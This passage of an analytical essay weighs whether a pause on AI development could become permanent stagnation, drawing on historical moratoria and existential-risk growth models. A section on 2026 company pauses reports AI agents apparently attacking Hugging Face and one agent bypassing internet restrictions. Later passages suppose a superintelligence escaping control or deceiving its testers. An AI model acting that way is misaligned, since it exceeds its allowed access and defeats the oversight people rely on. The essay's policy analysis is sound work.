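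Scientists can also underestimate how long they will stop. In January 2012, leading influenza researchers announced a 60-day halt to experiments that made bird flu spread more easily between mammals, but it lasted about a year. The American funding pause that began in 2014 ended after three years, but in May 2025 a presidential order again suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

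Germany is Barnett's main example of a temporary measure that became entrenched. After the accident at Fukushima in Japan, the German government announced a three-month moratorium, and within months it had committed itself to closing every reactor. But Germany had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and the government had extended the reactors' lives only in late 2010. The moratorium brought back an older policy that already had strong support. Japan also shut all its reactors but began restarting them in 2015. Whether a shutdown lasts after a frightening event seems to depend partly on how strong the opposition was beforehand.

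An expiry date does not guarantee that a restriction will be temporary, as the American rule on germline editing shows. Since 2015, Congress has included a clause in the annual spending law to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to start a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo. The clause expires with each spending law, but legislators have kept renewing it. In 2019 a House subcommittee removed it, and the full committee put it back within weeks. Few patients or companies were demanding a change, since most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can test their embryos instead.

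A ban can also discourage the research that would justify lifting it. The United States banned supersonic flight over land because of the noise, but the rule limited speed and made no general exception for quiet aircraft. A company that solved the noise problem would still have needed special permission to fly, so few had a reason to try. The same could happen with AI. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers have a nearly finished system to study, and a ban on building such systems would prevent that. But the ban on supersonic flight does not fully explain why supersonic travel failed. Airlines could still fly at supersonic speed over the oceans, but none did after Concorde retired in 2003, largely because fuel and maintenance cost so much.

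European governments ended their freeze on genetically modified crops, but farmers there hardly adopted them. In 1999, five countries declared that they would block approvals until stricter rules were in place, and they had enough votes to maintain the freeze. When approvals resumed in 2004, most governments still opposed planting the crops at home, and in 2015 the European Union gave them more freedom to forbid it. Decades of successful harvests in the Americas did not persuade them. Success abroad therefore doesn't always end a ban, especially if the country can import what it refuses to produce, as Europe does with large amounts of genetically modified soya for animal feed.

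American nuclear power shows how a slowdown can do lasting damage. When builders started new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, they had to rebuild supply chains and skills that had declined over three decades. The reactors opened about seven years late, at more than twice the expected cost. That slowdown affected only one industry, and engineers abroad kept building reactors throughout it, whereas after a worldwide pause on AI, nobody would have recent experience to pass on.

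### The AI companies' pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI found that its AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it then paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

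OpenAI announced the wider pause in September, after one of its agents bypassed restrictions on its internet access. The pause covered nearly all training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The pause has no end date, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the condition, and it loses customers while it waits.

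Its competitor Anthropic did not wait and released a new model the same week, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Earlier in the year, Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

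These pauses fit Bostrom's expectation that competition keeps a company's pause short. They are weak evidence about a government moratorium, which would bind competitors too and so remove most of the pressure to resume.

### What the cases can show about a permanent global ban

The cases show that temporary restrictions sometimes last for decades, but not how often. Writers choose examples that are famous or suit their argument. Most people forget a moratorium that ended quietly after six months, and nobody can list the inventions that a ban kept people from imagining. A fair estimate would need a list of every serious moratorium, regardless of how it ended.

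None of these restrictions stopped technology as a whole. American companies did not break ground on a new reactor project for 35 years, but they kept generating electricity from coal, gas and the reactors they already had or were finishing, and the economy kept growing. Germline editing, supersonic travel and modified crops also had substitutes. If AI became the main source of new research, it would have no comparable substitute, so a ban would do far more harm than any restriction in the table. Governments would have a stronger reason to lift the ban, but the damage would be much worse if they did not.

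Germline editing is the technology closest to being banned worldwide, and national laws and professional disapproval have enforced the ban without a police state. He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who broke the taboo, went to prison, and few researchers defended him. This is encouraging for people who want a long pause on AI and think Barnett exaggerates the force it would need. But the germline ban can survive an occasional violation because one scientist can produce only a few edited children, whereas a single group that built superintelligence in secret might end an AI ban for everyone.

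The cases are also too recent to distinguish a long ban from a permanent one. If a ban has a constant 2 percent chance of repeal each year, it has a 36 percent chance of lasting fifty years, so the survival of a few bans for that long is unsurprising even if none is permanent. It has a 13 percent chance of lasting a century and less than a 2 percent chance of lasting two centuries. For a ban to be permanent, its yearly chance of repeal has to keep falling towards zero. Stigma, habit and a world without competitors might have that effect, but no modern technology ban has lasted long enough to test this.

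Even a ban lasting a century or two might cause permanent stagnation if the population were shrinking and nobody maintained the necessary skills.

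## Whether a civilization that stops advancing would be safe

A civilization that stopped advancing would invent no new ways to destroy itself, but it would keep the ones it already had. The fifth premise of the stagnation argument is that one of these would eventually destroy it. If so, a permanent ban adopted for safety would delay catastrophe but not prevent it.

### How a small yearly risk adds up

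If the hazard rate, the chance per year of an existential catastrophe, stays constant at δ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−δt). At 0.1 percent a year, a civilization has a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 years and about a 0.005 percent chance of surviving 10,000.

Natural disasters are far less dangerous. *Existential Risk and Growth* cites an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019) that the natural hazard rate is below one in 870,000 a year, based on the record of large natural catastrophes and the typical survival of other mammal species. At that rate, humanity would have at least an 89 percent chance of surviving natural hazards for 100,000 years. The safety of a plateau therefore depends mostly on dangers that people have created.

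Nobody has measured the risks that would remain if technology stopped advancing. The figure of 0.1 percent a year is an assumption from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change. Readers suggested lower figures in the comments on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Aschenbrenner's forum post sharing a draft of his growth model. One reader started from Ord's estimates, which imply about a 19 percent chance that human activity causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. If growth stopped now, the reader reasoned, nobody would build misaligned AI and engineered pandemics would be less likely, which might leave a risk of 0.3 to 4 percent a century.

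A reply pointed out that most of the risk in Ord's estimate comes from technologies that do not exist yet, so the present risk might be only about 1 percent a century. Most of that would come from existing nuclear weapons and climate instability, and stopping growth might reduce it only to 0.8 percent. The table shows the chance of survival for each of these guesses if the risk per century never changes.

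| Hazard rate on the plateau | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 37% | 0.005% | practically zero |
| 4% a century | 66% | 2% | practically zero |
| 0.8% a century | 92% | 45% | 0.03% |
| 0.3% a century | 97% | 74% | 5% |
| Natural disasters only (1 in 870,000 a year) | 99.9% | 99% | 89% |

At the lower rates, a civilization that stopped advancing would be fairly safe over any period that governments plan for, but it would probably not survive 100,000 years. Man-made risk also makes a slow escape from stagnation less likely. Jones's stable population of human researchers needed 33,000 years to improve technology tenfold, and had a 72 percent chance of lasting that long if it faced only natural disasters. Adding a man-made risk of 0.8 percent a century reduces that chance to 5 percent. Civilization would be much more likely to survive a plateau that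 ended after 500 years, with a 96 percent chance at 0.8 percent a century and a 61 percent chance at 0.1 percent a year.

### Dangers that persist and dangers that people face once

Nuclear arsenals pose a state risk, which accumulates for as long as civilization stays at a given level of technology. A transition risk comes from developing a new technology, and people face it only once. Suppose the arsenals have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. Researchers could build a defence that would end this danger for good, but switching it on would have a 10 percent chance of destroying civilization.

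A society that builds the defence immediately has a 90 percent chance of surviving. A society that never builds it is safer for about 105 years, but after that its chance of having survived drops below 90 percent and keeps falling. A society that waits 105 years and then builds the same defence faces both risks and has an 81 percent chance of surviving. The delay helps only if people use the time to make the defence safer.

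Whether a civilization that stops advancing would be safe depends on whether most of the risk comes from developing new technologies or from existing ones. Stopping would eliminate the danger if all of it came from developing new technologies. But if existing technologies were the only source of danger, stopping would remove none of it and might prevent people from ever escaping it.

### Aschenbrenner's time of perils

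The model in Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, a later version of which appeared as a working paper in 2020, divides the economy into two sectors. One produces ordinary consumer goods, and the other produces safety, which includes pollution control and precautions that keep engineered pathogens inside laboratories. With the letters changed to avoid confusion with Jones's equation, the hazard rate is

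δ = kC^p / H^q

C is total consumption, H is total safety, and k is a constant. The exponents p and q measure how strongly consumption raises the hazard and how strongly safety lowers it. If both sectors double, the hazard changes by a factor of 2^(p−q). If q is larger than p, growth makes the world safer even if people never devote a larger share of the economy to safety. If p exceeds q by 0.5, each doubling raises the hazard by 41 percent, so people can survive in the long run only by moving more and more workers and scientists into safety.

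Aschenbrenner argues that people have good reason to spend more on safety as they get richer. An extra dollar of consumption matters less to them, while an extra year of life is worth more because they live it better. In his essay for Works in Progress, he points out that people now sacrifice much more to prevent deaths than they did a century ago. In his model, a poor society spends nearly everything on consumption, and the danger grows with its economy. Once the society is rich enough, it shifts resources into safety and the danger starts to fall.

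A graph of the hazard rate over time then looks like an upside-down U. Aschenbrenner calls it the existential risk Kuznets curve, after the environmental Kuznets curve, a similar pattern in pollution. The hump is the time of perils, when catastrophe risk is high but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through. Stagnation would keep humanity in this period, while faster growth would end it sooner. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that faster growth may raise the risk in each year but means fewer dangerous years.

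In the model, if p is much larger than q and research gets harder quickly, safety can never catch up, and a catastrophe eventually happens however people divide their resources.

### Why stopping for good makes a catastrophe certain

Aschenbrenner rewrote the paper with the economist Philip Trammell, and their 2024 version starts with a simpler case. The hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A, which includes protective inventions such as vaccines as well as dangerous ones. The chance that humanity never destroys itself is

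S = e^(−X), where X = ∫ δ(A) dt

X is the cumulative risk, the hazard rate added up over all future time. S is above zero only if the hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough to keep X finite. A civilization that settles at any constant hazard rate above zero, however low, eventually destroys itself.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner then add up the risk by level of technology instead of by year:

X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

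Ȧ is the speed at which technology is advancing when it reaches level A, so 1/Ȧ measures how long civilization stays near that level. If the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year during a stretch of technological development that takes 20 years, that stretch adds 0.02 to the cumulative risk, X. Advancing twice as fast would reduce the addition to 0.01. Faster progress lowers the cumulative risk even while technology is becoming more dangerous, because people spend less time in each dangerous stage that they will pass through anyway.

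If technology stops advancing for good, people face the risks of the last level they reached forever. Cumulative risk (X) becomes infinite and the probability of survival (S) falls to zero, even if continued progress would have given them a good chance of surviving. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that returning to an earlier, safer level would not help for long. If a disaster returned the world to its condition in 1924, people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialization again, and with enough repetitions, one of those centuries would presumably end in catastrophe.

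This argument is much weaker against a temporary halt. A ten-year halt at a hazard rate of 0.1 percent adds only 0.01 to X, which lowers the chance of survival by about 1 percent of its previous value. If technology later caught up completely, a halt could even reduce the cumulative risk in this model, because people would spend longer at lower levels of technology and less time at the levels they passed through while catching up. This requires that the hazard rate rise with technology and that catching up quickly not be dangerous in itself.

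### How quickly the danger has to fall

The simple model gives no reason to expect the hazard rate to fall, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety, whether by banning risky products or by paying for measures such as pandemic detection. They show that the Kuznets curve appears even if the planner discounts future welfare at an ordinary rate and so cares little about distant generations.

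The result depends on γ, a standard measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The simulation sets γ at 1.5, which means that doubling a person's consumption reduces the value of another dollar to about 35 percent of what it was. Long-run survival is possible in the model only if γ is above 1. Below 1, people keep wanting more consumption so strongly that the planner never makes the world safe enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several studies that support a value above 1.

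One simulation begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. In it, the annual risk that humanity destroys itself reaches 0.1 percent today, rises for about another 25 years and then declines. This gives humanity about a 65 percent chance of never destroying itself from today onwards. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points. A civilization that stayed at today's annual risk would reach the same total risk of about 35 percent in about 430 years, and its total risk would keep rising after that.

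These numbers are illustrative. Trammell and Aschenbrenner took the 0.1 percent from Stern and chose some of the other values to make the curve easy to see. Still, the simulation gives a rough idea of how the ceiling in Jones's model could affect safety. In Jones's main example, a shrinking population leaves technology 59 percent above today's level, and the simulated hazard rate peaks at about 65 percent above it. The Empty Planet would therefore be stuck near the most dangerous point, with a hazard rate of about 0.17 percent a year and about a 50 percent chance of surviving 400 years.

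Very slow progress may not be enough either. With the values Trammell and Aschenbrenner use in their simulation, the danger falls soon enough only if technology grows faster than the fifth power of elapsed time, which means improving more than 32-fold each time the elapsed time doubles. In Jones's model, a constant number of researchers improves technology only about 1.26-fold over each doubling. The two models were not designed to be combined, but together they suggest that a stable population without AI could keep advancing for as long as it lasted and still be certain to destroy itself eventually. Slow human research, which earlier looked like a way to avoid permanent stagnation, might then fail because civilization would not survive long enough.

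### When the danger comes from new inventions

Everything so far has concerned state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider a world in which developing new technologies is dangerous, for example because a frontier laboratory might create a virus. The hazard rate then depends on the speed of development raised to a power ζ.

If ζ is 1, the total risk of getting from one level of technology to another is the same at any speed of development. Jones modelled this case as Russian roulette, in which pulling the trigger five times in a minute is as dangerous as five times in a year. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk, perhaps because simultaneous experiments are harder to control. If ζ is 0.5, doubling the speed reduces the total risk by 29 percent.

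Whatever the value of ζ, a civilization that faces only transition risk is safest if it stops developing new technology, because it then avoids all later experiments. This is the main exception to the claim that stagnation is dangerous. A complete stop could be safe even if slowing down is not, because a society that slows down still performs every dangerous experiment.

A sensible planner would respond to faster and riskier development by spending more on safety. With the simulation's parameter values, once the planner has started to restrict risky technology, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk for any ζ below 5. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates this effect because it assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new pathogens does this, but protective equipment that each laboratory has to buy does not.

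The December 2025 revision of *Existential Risk and Growth* examines what rate of technological growth minimizes total risk when both state risk and transition risk are present. Its abstract describes this rate as "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, slower growth makes people both poorer and less safe. A passage in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) adds that transition risk can limit the safest growth rate, but that "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive".

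2PM, a business publication, treats this as refuting anyone who wants to slow down. But a positive growth rate can still be much lower than the present one. If rapid development is especially dangerous, the safest policy could be to slow down a lot without stopping completely and permanently.

The phrase "any state risk at all" also depends on the model's assumption of an unlimited future. Suppose existing technology has only a one in ten million chance of causing a catastrophe each year. On a permanent plateau, people would have only about an 8 percent chance of destroying themselves before a natural disaster struck. Many people would prefer that to a 30 percent chance of dying in a single experiment. The plateau would still lose most of what Bostrom values, since a society that cannot advance may have no defence against the natural disaster.

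### Whether a plateau could become safer over time

Existing technology could become less dangerous without new inventions, for example if governments dismantled nuclear weapons or improved relations with their rivals. The reader who suggested 0.3 to 4 percent a century expected the hazard rate to drop soon after growth stopped, because nobody would be creating new dangers. Another reader replied that this expectation might depend mostly on safety work continuing, and agreed that the hazard rate could fall to zero in Aschenbrenner's model if the safety sector kept growing while consumption stayed constant.

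Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example that supports this objection, though they use it to make a different point. They set the hazard rate equal to A / (1 + t)², where A is the level of technology, t is time, and the denominator represents protective policies, which improve over time regardless of technology. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative risk is infinite and nobody survives in the long run. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If A stays at its starting level of 1, the chance is 37 percent. Stagnation is the safest path in this example because people need better policies, which come with time, more than they need better technology.

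A civilization that stops advancing can be safe if its annual risk of destruction keeps falling. If that risk started at 0.1 percent and halved every century, the civilization would have an 87 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. Continuing to halve the risk would be difficult. After ten centuries, it would have to be about one in a million a year, and it would have to stay at least that low through wars and changes of government. People who had dismantled every nuclear weapon would still know how to build them. If the risk stopped falling at one in 10,000 a year, the civilization would have an even chance of lasting about 7,000 years.

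A more patient society would also be safer. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a proportional fall in the rate at which people discount the future has a similar effect to a proportional rise in the level of technology. People whose technology had stopped advancing could gain some of the safety that greater wealth would have brought if they came to care twice as much about the future. But this change would lower the hazard rate only once. For the rate to keep falling, each generation would have to care more about the future than the last.

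Safety also depends on why the civilization stopped advancing. If governments banned only AI, other researchers could keep developing vaccines and better ways to detect pathogens. If technology levelled off because there were too few researchers, safety research would slow down with everything else. And a world government that banned most research to protect its power might ban some research that would have made people safer.

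*Safe Stasis Fallacy* also argues that society would keep changing even if technology did not. Alliances would break down and new ideologies would appear, so a weapon that was under control in one century might fall into worse hands in the next. The essay does not conclude that progress is always safer. Both paths are dangerous, and people who accept that stasis carries large risks can still disagree about whether to speed up or stop.

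### Doubts about the time of perils

Growth is safer than a plateau in these models only if the danger eventually passes. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that it will. According to *Summary*, he regards the Kuznets curve as the best argument for the time of perils but objects that risk in Aschenbrenner's 2020 model rises with consumption, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from new technology. A rich society that chose to consume less might still face engineered pathogens.

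Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 model answers only part of this criticism. They believe it answers the criticism because its hazard rate depends directly on technology, but they still assume that a society could make itself safer by holding its consumption steady and spending all the gains from new technology on protection. If new dangers grew faster than that spending could contain them, people would have to become steadily poorer to stay safe. Whether technology will eventually make defence or attack cheaper is an empirical question, and they assume a favourable answer.

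If Thorstad is right that the danger will not pass, a catastrophe is eventually certain with or without growth, but a plateau may delay it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that faster growth can shorten a civilization's expected life when γ is below 1. If γ is 0.5 and the other values in their simulation stay the same, the hazard rate of a growing economy approaches 0.5 percent a year, which gives it an expected life of about 200 years. A civilization that stopped growing when its hazard rate was 0.1 percent a year could expect to last 1,000 years. Thorstad's doubts therefore weaken the fifth premise considerably, although they also mean that a plateau would sacrifice a smaller future.

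Some effective altruists who studied the 2020 model closely thought it should change people's minds only a little. Equally reasonable assumptions can reverse its conclusions. For instance, the exponents p and q might not stay constant, because people could switch to less dangerous products or develop much better safety technology later. They thought the modest claim that richer people have reason to spend more on survival was robust.

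A larger problem is that the planner acts for the whole world, while real governments compete. One reader of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* worried that rivalry between nations could substantially change the results. A planner who weighed everyone's interests would never have built thousands of nuclear warheads, because they protect each country mainly from other countries. But governments built them, and greater wealth made them easier to pay for. Getting richer does not by itself remove the fear that a rival will gain an advantage.

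Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Shulman and Thornley (2024), who argue that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes even if they discount the future in the usual way. They reply that slowing technology reduces total risk only if such policy failures are severe and lasting enough to outweigh the safety that growth would bring. They also stress that their paper is not an argument against strict regulation of dangerous technologies. In their model, growth makes people safer largely because it leads to strict regulation sooner.

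### What carries over to artificial intelligence

In January 2025 slides on *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite building an AI "with unknown but immediate impact" as an example of a transition risk. Most of the danger that worries supporters of a pause is of this kind. They fear that the first superintelligence will escape human control, a danger people would face once, when they built it.

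This removes the main reason for hurrying. Getting through a dangerous level of technology faster reduces the time spent at it, but haste does not make the first launch of a superintelligence safer and could make it more dangerous. Readers of the 2019 draft raised an argument by the programmer Wei Dai that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and receives less effort, so slower growth would give safety researchers time to catch up. They also cited Yudkowsky's view that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people than work on safe AI and gains more from extra computing power. If either argument is right, ζ is probably above 1 for AI, and the most dangerous part of a pause could be the rush to catch up afterward.

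The safety benefits of the Kuznets curve may also come too late. Growth makes people safer by first making them richer, which takes decades in the simulation, while AI companies are trying to build superintelligence much sooner. A reader in the same discussion concluded that if AI arrives within 50 to 100 years, the long-term benefits of faster growth might never materialize. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* similarly argued that if the danger is low now but will peak very high with AI, speeding towards that peak is hard to justify. The commenter would rather lower the peak by devoting more resources to safety while keeping growth constant.

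*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies the Kuznets curve to AI that could transform the economy and describes another way the curve could fail. If developers fix such an AI's goals before people understand how dangerous further growth is, the AI may underestimate the risk and never take the necessary precautions, and people would no longer be able to choose safety once they were rich enough to want it.

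AI also creates state risks. Existing systems that help people design pathogens or attack computer networks remain dangerous for as long as they are in use, and a ban on building better ones would not remove them. A permanent ban could also deprive people of the AI they would need to defend against these and older dangers. The case against such a ban is strongest if safe superintelligence would protect humanity from nearly all other risks.

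Suppose that it would, but that building it has a 30 percent chance of killing everyone and no research can reduce that. A world that refused ever to build it would be safer at first. If the risk from other dangers were 0.1 percent a year, the cumulative risk would reach 30 percent after about 360 years. At 0.8 percent a century, that would take about 4,400 years. Either period is long enough for people to change their minds about a ban, so the fifth premise is a strong objection to a pause only if the pause is likely to become permanent.

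## Calculating when a pause on AI is worth its stagnation risk

A pause on AI could make superintelligence safer, but it would prolong other dangers and might never end. Anyone deciding whether to pause needs to know how large these effects are.

### Launching now or in ten years

Suppose that superintelligence built today would have a 20 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, that ten years of safety research would reduce this to 10 percent, and that other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance per year of destroying civilization. These figures and the waiting times worked out below are illustrative, not published estimates.

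People who build superintelligence now have an 80 percent chance of success. People who pause have a 99 percent chance of surviving the ten years and then a 90 percent chance of a successful launch, which makes 89.1 percent, provided that the pause ends. If a permanent plateau is worth nothing, the pause pays as long as its chance of becoming permanent is below about 10 percent. In general, the limit is

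p = 1 − (1 − r₀) / ((1 − r₁)e^(−δT))

Here r₀ and r₁ are the risks of launching before and after the pause, T is its length in years, and δ is the hazard rate from everything except AI.

If the ten years reduce the risk only from 5 to 4 percent, the limit falls to about 0.05 percent, or one in 2,000, because the other dangers offset nearly the whole gain. This result is very sensitive to the hazard rate. At 0.8 percent a century, one of the lower guesses discussed earlier, the limit rises to about 1 percent. People who think AI is already fairly safe therefore need an accurate figure for the other dangers, which nobody has.

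The limit also falls if safety research takes longer. If it takes fifty years to reduce the risk from 20 to 10 percent, the chance that the pause becomes permanent has to stay below 6.6 percent. If it takes more than about 118 years, the pause does more harm than good even if it is certain to end.

The next table shows what changes if a plateau has some share of the value of a successful launch. A share of one half would fit the plateau described earlier that is as likely to restart progress as to be destroyed.

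| Risk of launching before and after a ten-year pause | Limit if a plateau is worth nothing | Limit if it is worth half as much as success | Limit if it is worth 80% as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, then 4% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 20%, then 10% | 10% | 23% | 92% |
| 50%, then 40% | 16% | 95% | No limit |

A plateau is better than a launch when its share of a successful launch's value is larger than the chance that a launch succeeds, as in the table's bottom right corner. A pause that never ends is then no loss. The moral disagreement about plateaus therefore matters most to people who think AI is very dangerous. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 5 percent gets a strict limit on stagnation risk in every column.

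The test requires the chance that a particular pause leads to a permanent plateau, which nobody has estimated carefully. Barnett's estimate of 10 to 50 percent cannot be used because it is for an indefinite pause.

### Binder's rule for how long to wait

Governments could choose any launch date, not just now or ten years from now. Bostrom credits Binder (2021) with a minimal model for choosing the date. The only aim in the model is to reach a good future, so nothing that happens during the wait has value in itself. The only benefit of waiting another year is a higher chance of a successful launch, and the only drawback is that civilization may be destroyed first.

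If P(t) is the chance that a launch in year t succeeds and S(t) is the chance that humanity survives until then, the best date is the one that maximizes S(t) × P(t). At that date,

P′(t) / P(t) = δ

P′(t) is the rate at which the chance of success is rising. In words, humanity should wait while the proportional yearly gain in the chance of success exceeds the background hazard, and launch when the two are equal.

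A launch risk of 0.2·e^(−0.1t) starts at 20 percent and falls by about a tenth each year. If the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, the reduction in launch risk from waiting another year equals the hazard after about 30 years, when the launch risk is about 1 percent. If the launch risk started at 80 percent, the wait would be only 14 years longer, because people would still launch once it fell to about 1 percent.

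The pause might also have a 1 percent chance each year of becoming permanent. If a plateau is worth nothing, this works like another deadly hazard and raises the total from 0.1 to 1.1 percent a year. People should then launch when the risk has fallen to about 10 percent, after only 7 years.

| Launch date | Chance of success if the pause is sure to end | Chance of success with a 1% yearly chance of permanence |
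|---|---|---|
| Now | 80% | 80% |
| After 7 years | 89% | 83% |
| After 30 years | 96% | 71% |

The thirty-year pause goes from the best of the three choices to worse than no pause. If the chance of the pause becoming permanent were above about 2.4 percent a year, even the first year of waiting would do more harm than good. At a yearly chance of 1 percent, the best pause would last about 13 years if a plateau kept half the value of success, and about 24 years if it kept nine tenths.

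These results assume that a pause has the same chance of becoming permanent every year, as it might if governments kept renewing it. That kind of risk is a reason to keep a pause short. The risk might instead come all at once, for instance if the campaign for a pause gave AI a lasting stigma. A one-off risk is a reason not to start a pause, but it doesn't affect the best length, since people have already taken the risk by the time they choose when to stop. In the example, a thirty-year pause would still be better than an immediate launch if the one-off risk were below about 17 percent.

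Binder's rule also implies that a permanent ban is a mistake if the background hazard always stays above some positive level. In that case, humanity should eventually launch superintelligence no matter how dangerous it is. A civilization that never launches is certain to be destroyed eventually, like Trammell and Aschenbrenner's civilization that stops advancing, so any chance of success is better.

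The rule also suggests why governments might launch AI too early. A government that saw a 1 percent yearly chance of its own destruction in a nuclear war would launch at a risk of about 9 percent, although humanity as a whole should wait until the risk falls to 1 percent. A new safety technique could increase the danger if it lowered the risk just enough for such a government to launch.

### Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

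Individuals face a much higher hazard than civilization does. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom assumes that the average person alive today has 40 years left, which is equivalent to a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. Using that hazard in Binder's rule reduces the thirty-year wait to zero. At a 20 percent risk, people would launch immediately, because they would be as likely to die because of the wait as to be saved by it.

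His own model counts years of life and takes a person-affecting view. He assumes that a well-behaved superintelligence would cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, or about 1,400 more years on average. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The limit is 97 percent. It falls to 33 percent if superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives.

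The limit is so high because 40 years is only about 3 percent of 1,400. Never launching would be almost worthless by comparison, even though it wouldn't shorten anyone's life. Bostrom bases this low value for the plateau entirely on the promise of very long lives, without counting any future people.

When people can also wait for safety research, the best delay depends on the starting risk, how quickly that risk falls and how much they care about distant years. The table shows some of Bostrom's results. In the last column, he also assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, and that each extra year is worth less to people who already have many.

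| Risk of launching now | Yearly fall in the risk | All years count equally | Later years discounted by 3% a year | Discounted, with better lives and diminishing value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | None | No wait | Never launch | No wait |
| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 76 years | 32 years |
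| 80% | 0.1% | No wait | 612 years | 123 years |
| 99% | 0.1% | 58 years | 825 years | 335 years |
| 99% | None | Never launch | Never launch | Never launch |

Long waits are best only when the risk from AI is high and falls slowly. If it falls quickly, a few years are enough. If it hardly falls at all, people who count every year equally would usually die before it had fallen enough to justify the wait.

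Discounting future years makes a successful launch less valuable relative to never launching. At 3 percent a year, the 1,400 years count for about 33 and the 40 years for about 18. Never launching is then worth more than half as much as success, so the go/no-go limit drops from 97 to 44 percent. Under the model, a launch is therefore not worthwhile at a 50 percent risk that research cannot reduce.

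For the people the model counts, the waits of several centuries are close to a permanent ban. At a constant 2.5 percent chance of death a year, fewer than one person in a million would live another 612 years, and because real people age, nobody would. A person-affecting calculation can therefore recommend a plateau that outlasts everyone it counts, and in the "never" cases a permanent one. Binder's model never recommends a permanent plateau as long as some background hazard remains.

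Bostrom's equations do not include the chance that a pause becomes permanent. Adding a 1 percent yearly chance of permanence shortens the best wait from 9.4 to about 6.9 years, if the starting risk is 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, and all years count equally. In the example for Binder's rule, the same addition cut the wait from 30 years to 7. The effect is smaller here because people who count only the living already treat each year's delay as a loss.

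### Why Bostrom prefers a late pause

Bostrom argues for a late pause because he thinks safety research will go fastest once researchers have a nearly finished system to study. Before developers widely deploy a system capable of AGI, researchers can test it under controlled conditions, increase its abilities gradually and use it to help with the research. He expects these gains to run out as researchers solve the easier problems.

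In his main scenarios, the launch risk falls by 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes available, by 25 percent a year for the next year, by 5 or 10 percent a year for the next five years, and by 2 percent a year after that. A risk of 20 percent would fall to about 10.5 percent in the first 1.3 years, but five more years at 5 percent a year would lower it only to about 8 percent. If AGI is available now and the initial risk is 20 or 50 percent, the best pause in this version is therefore 1.3 years. If the initial risk is 80 percent, the best pause is 6.3 years.

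Bostrom also asks what people should do if they can speed up the work that comes before AGI. In one example, AGI would otherwise arrive in five years, the risk is now 20 percent, and safety research reduces it by 5 percent a year until AGI arrives. The best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is then to reach AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years before AGI would have arrived by default.

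A shorter pause should reassure anyone who worries about permanent stagnation. A 1.3-year pause that halves a 20 percent risk would be worthwhile even if it had a one-off chance of about 10 percent of becoming permanent, the same limit as for the ten-year pause in the opening example. But if each year of pausing carried a 1 percent chance of permanence, the short pause would have only about a 1.3 percent chance of becoming permanent, compared with almost 10 percent for the ten-year pause.

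The recommendation depends on the size of the burst of safety progress, which Bostrom chose himself. He also assumes that the system does no serious harm while people study it. If a nearly finished superintelligence could deceive its testers or escape from them, the months after AGI would be the most dangerous time to rely on for safety progress, and people would have wanted the extra years before AGI.

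In another version, nobody knows at the start how dangerous the system is, and tests give imperfect information about it. The best launch date then depends on the results, coming earlier if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and lets people accept a slightly higher risk. Bostrom stresses that tests are useful only if the people in charge will act on the results. A government that kept its ban whatever the tests found would lose this benefit and make a plateau more likely.

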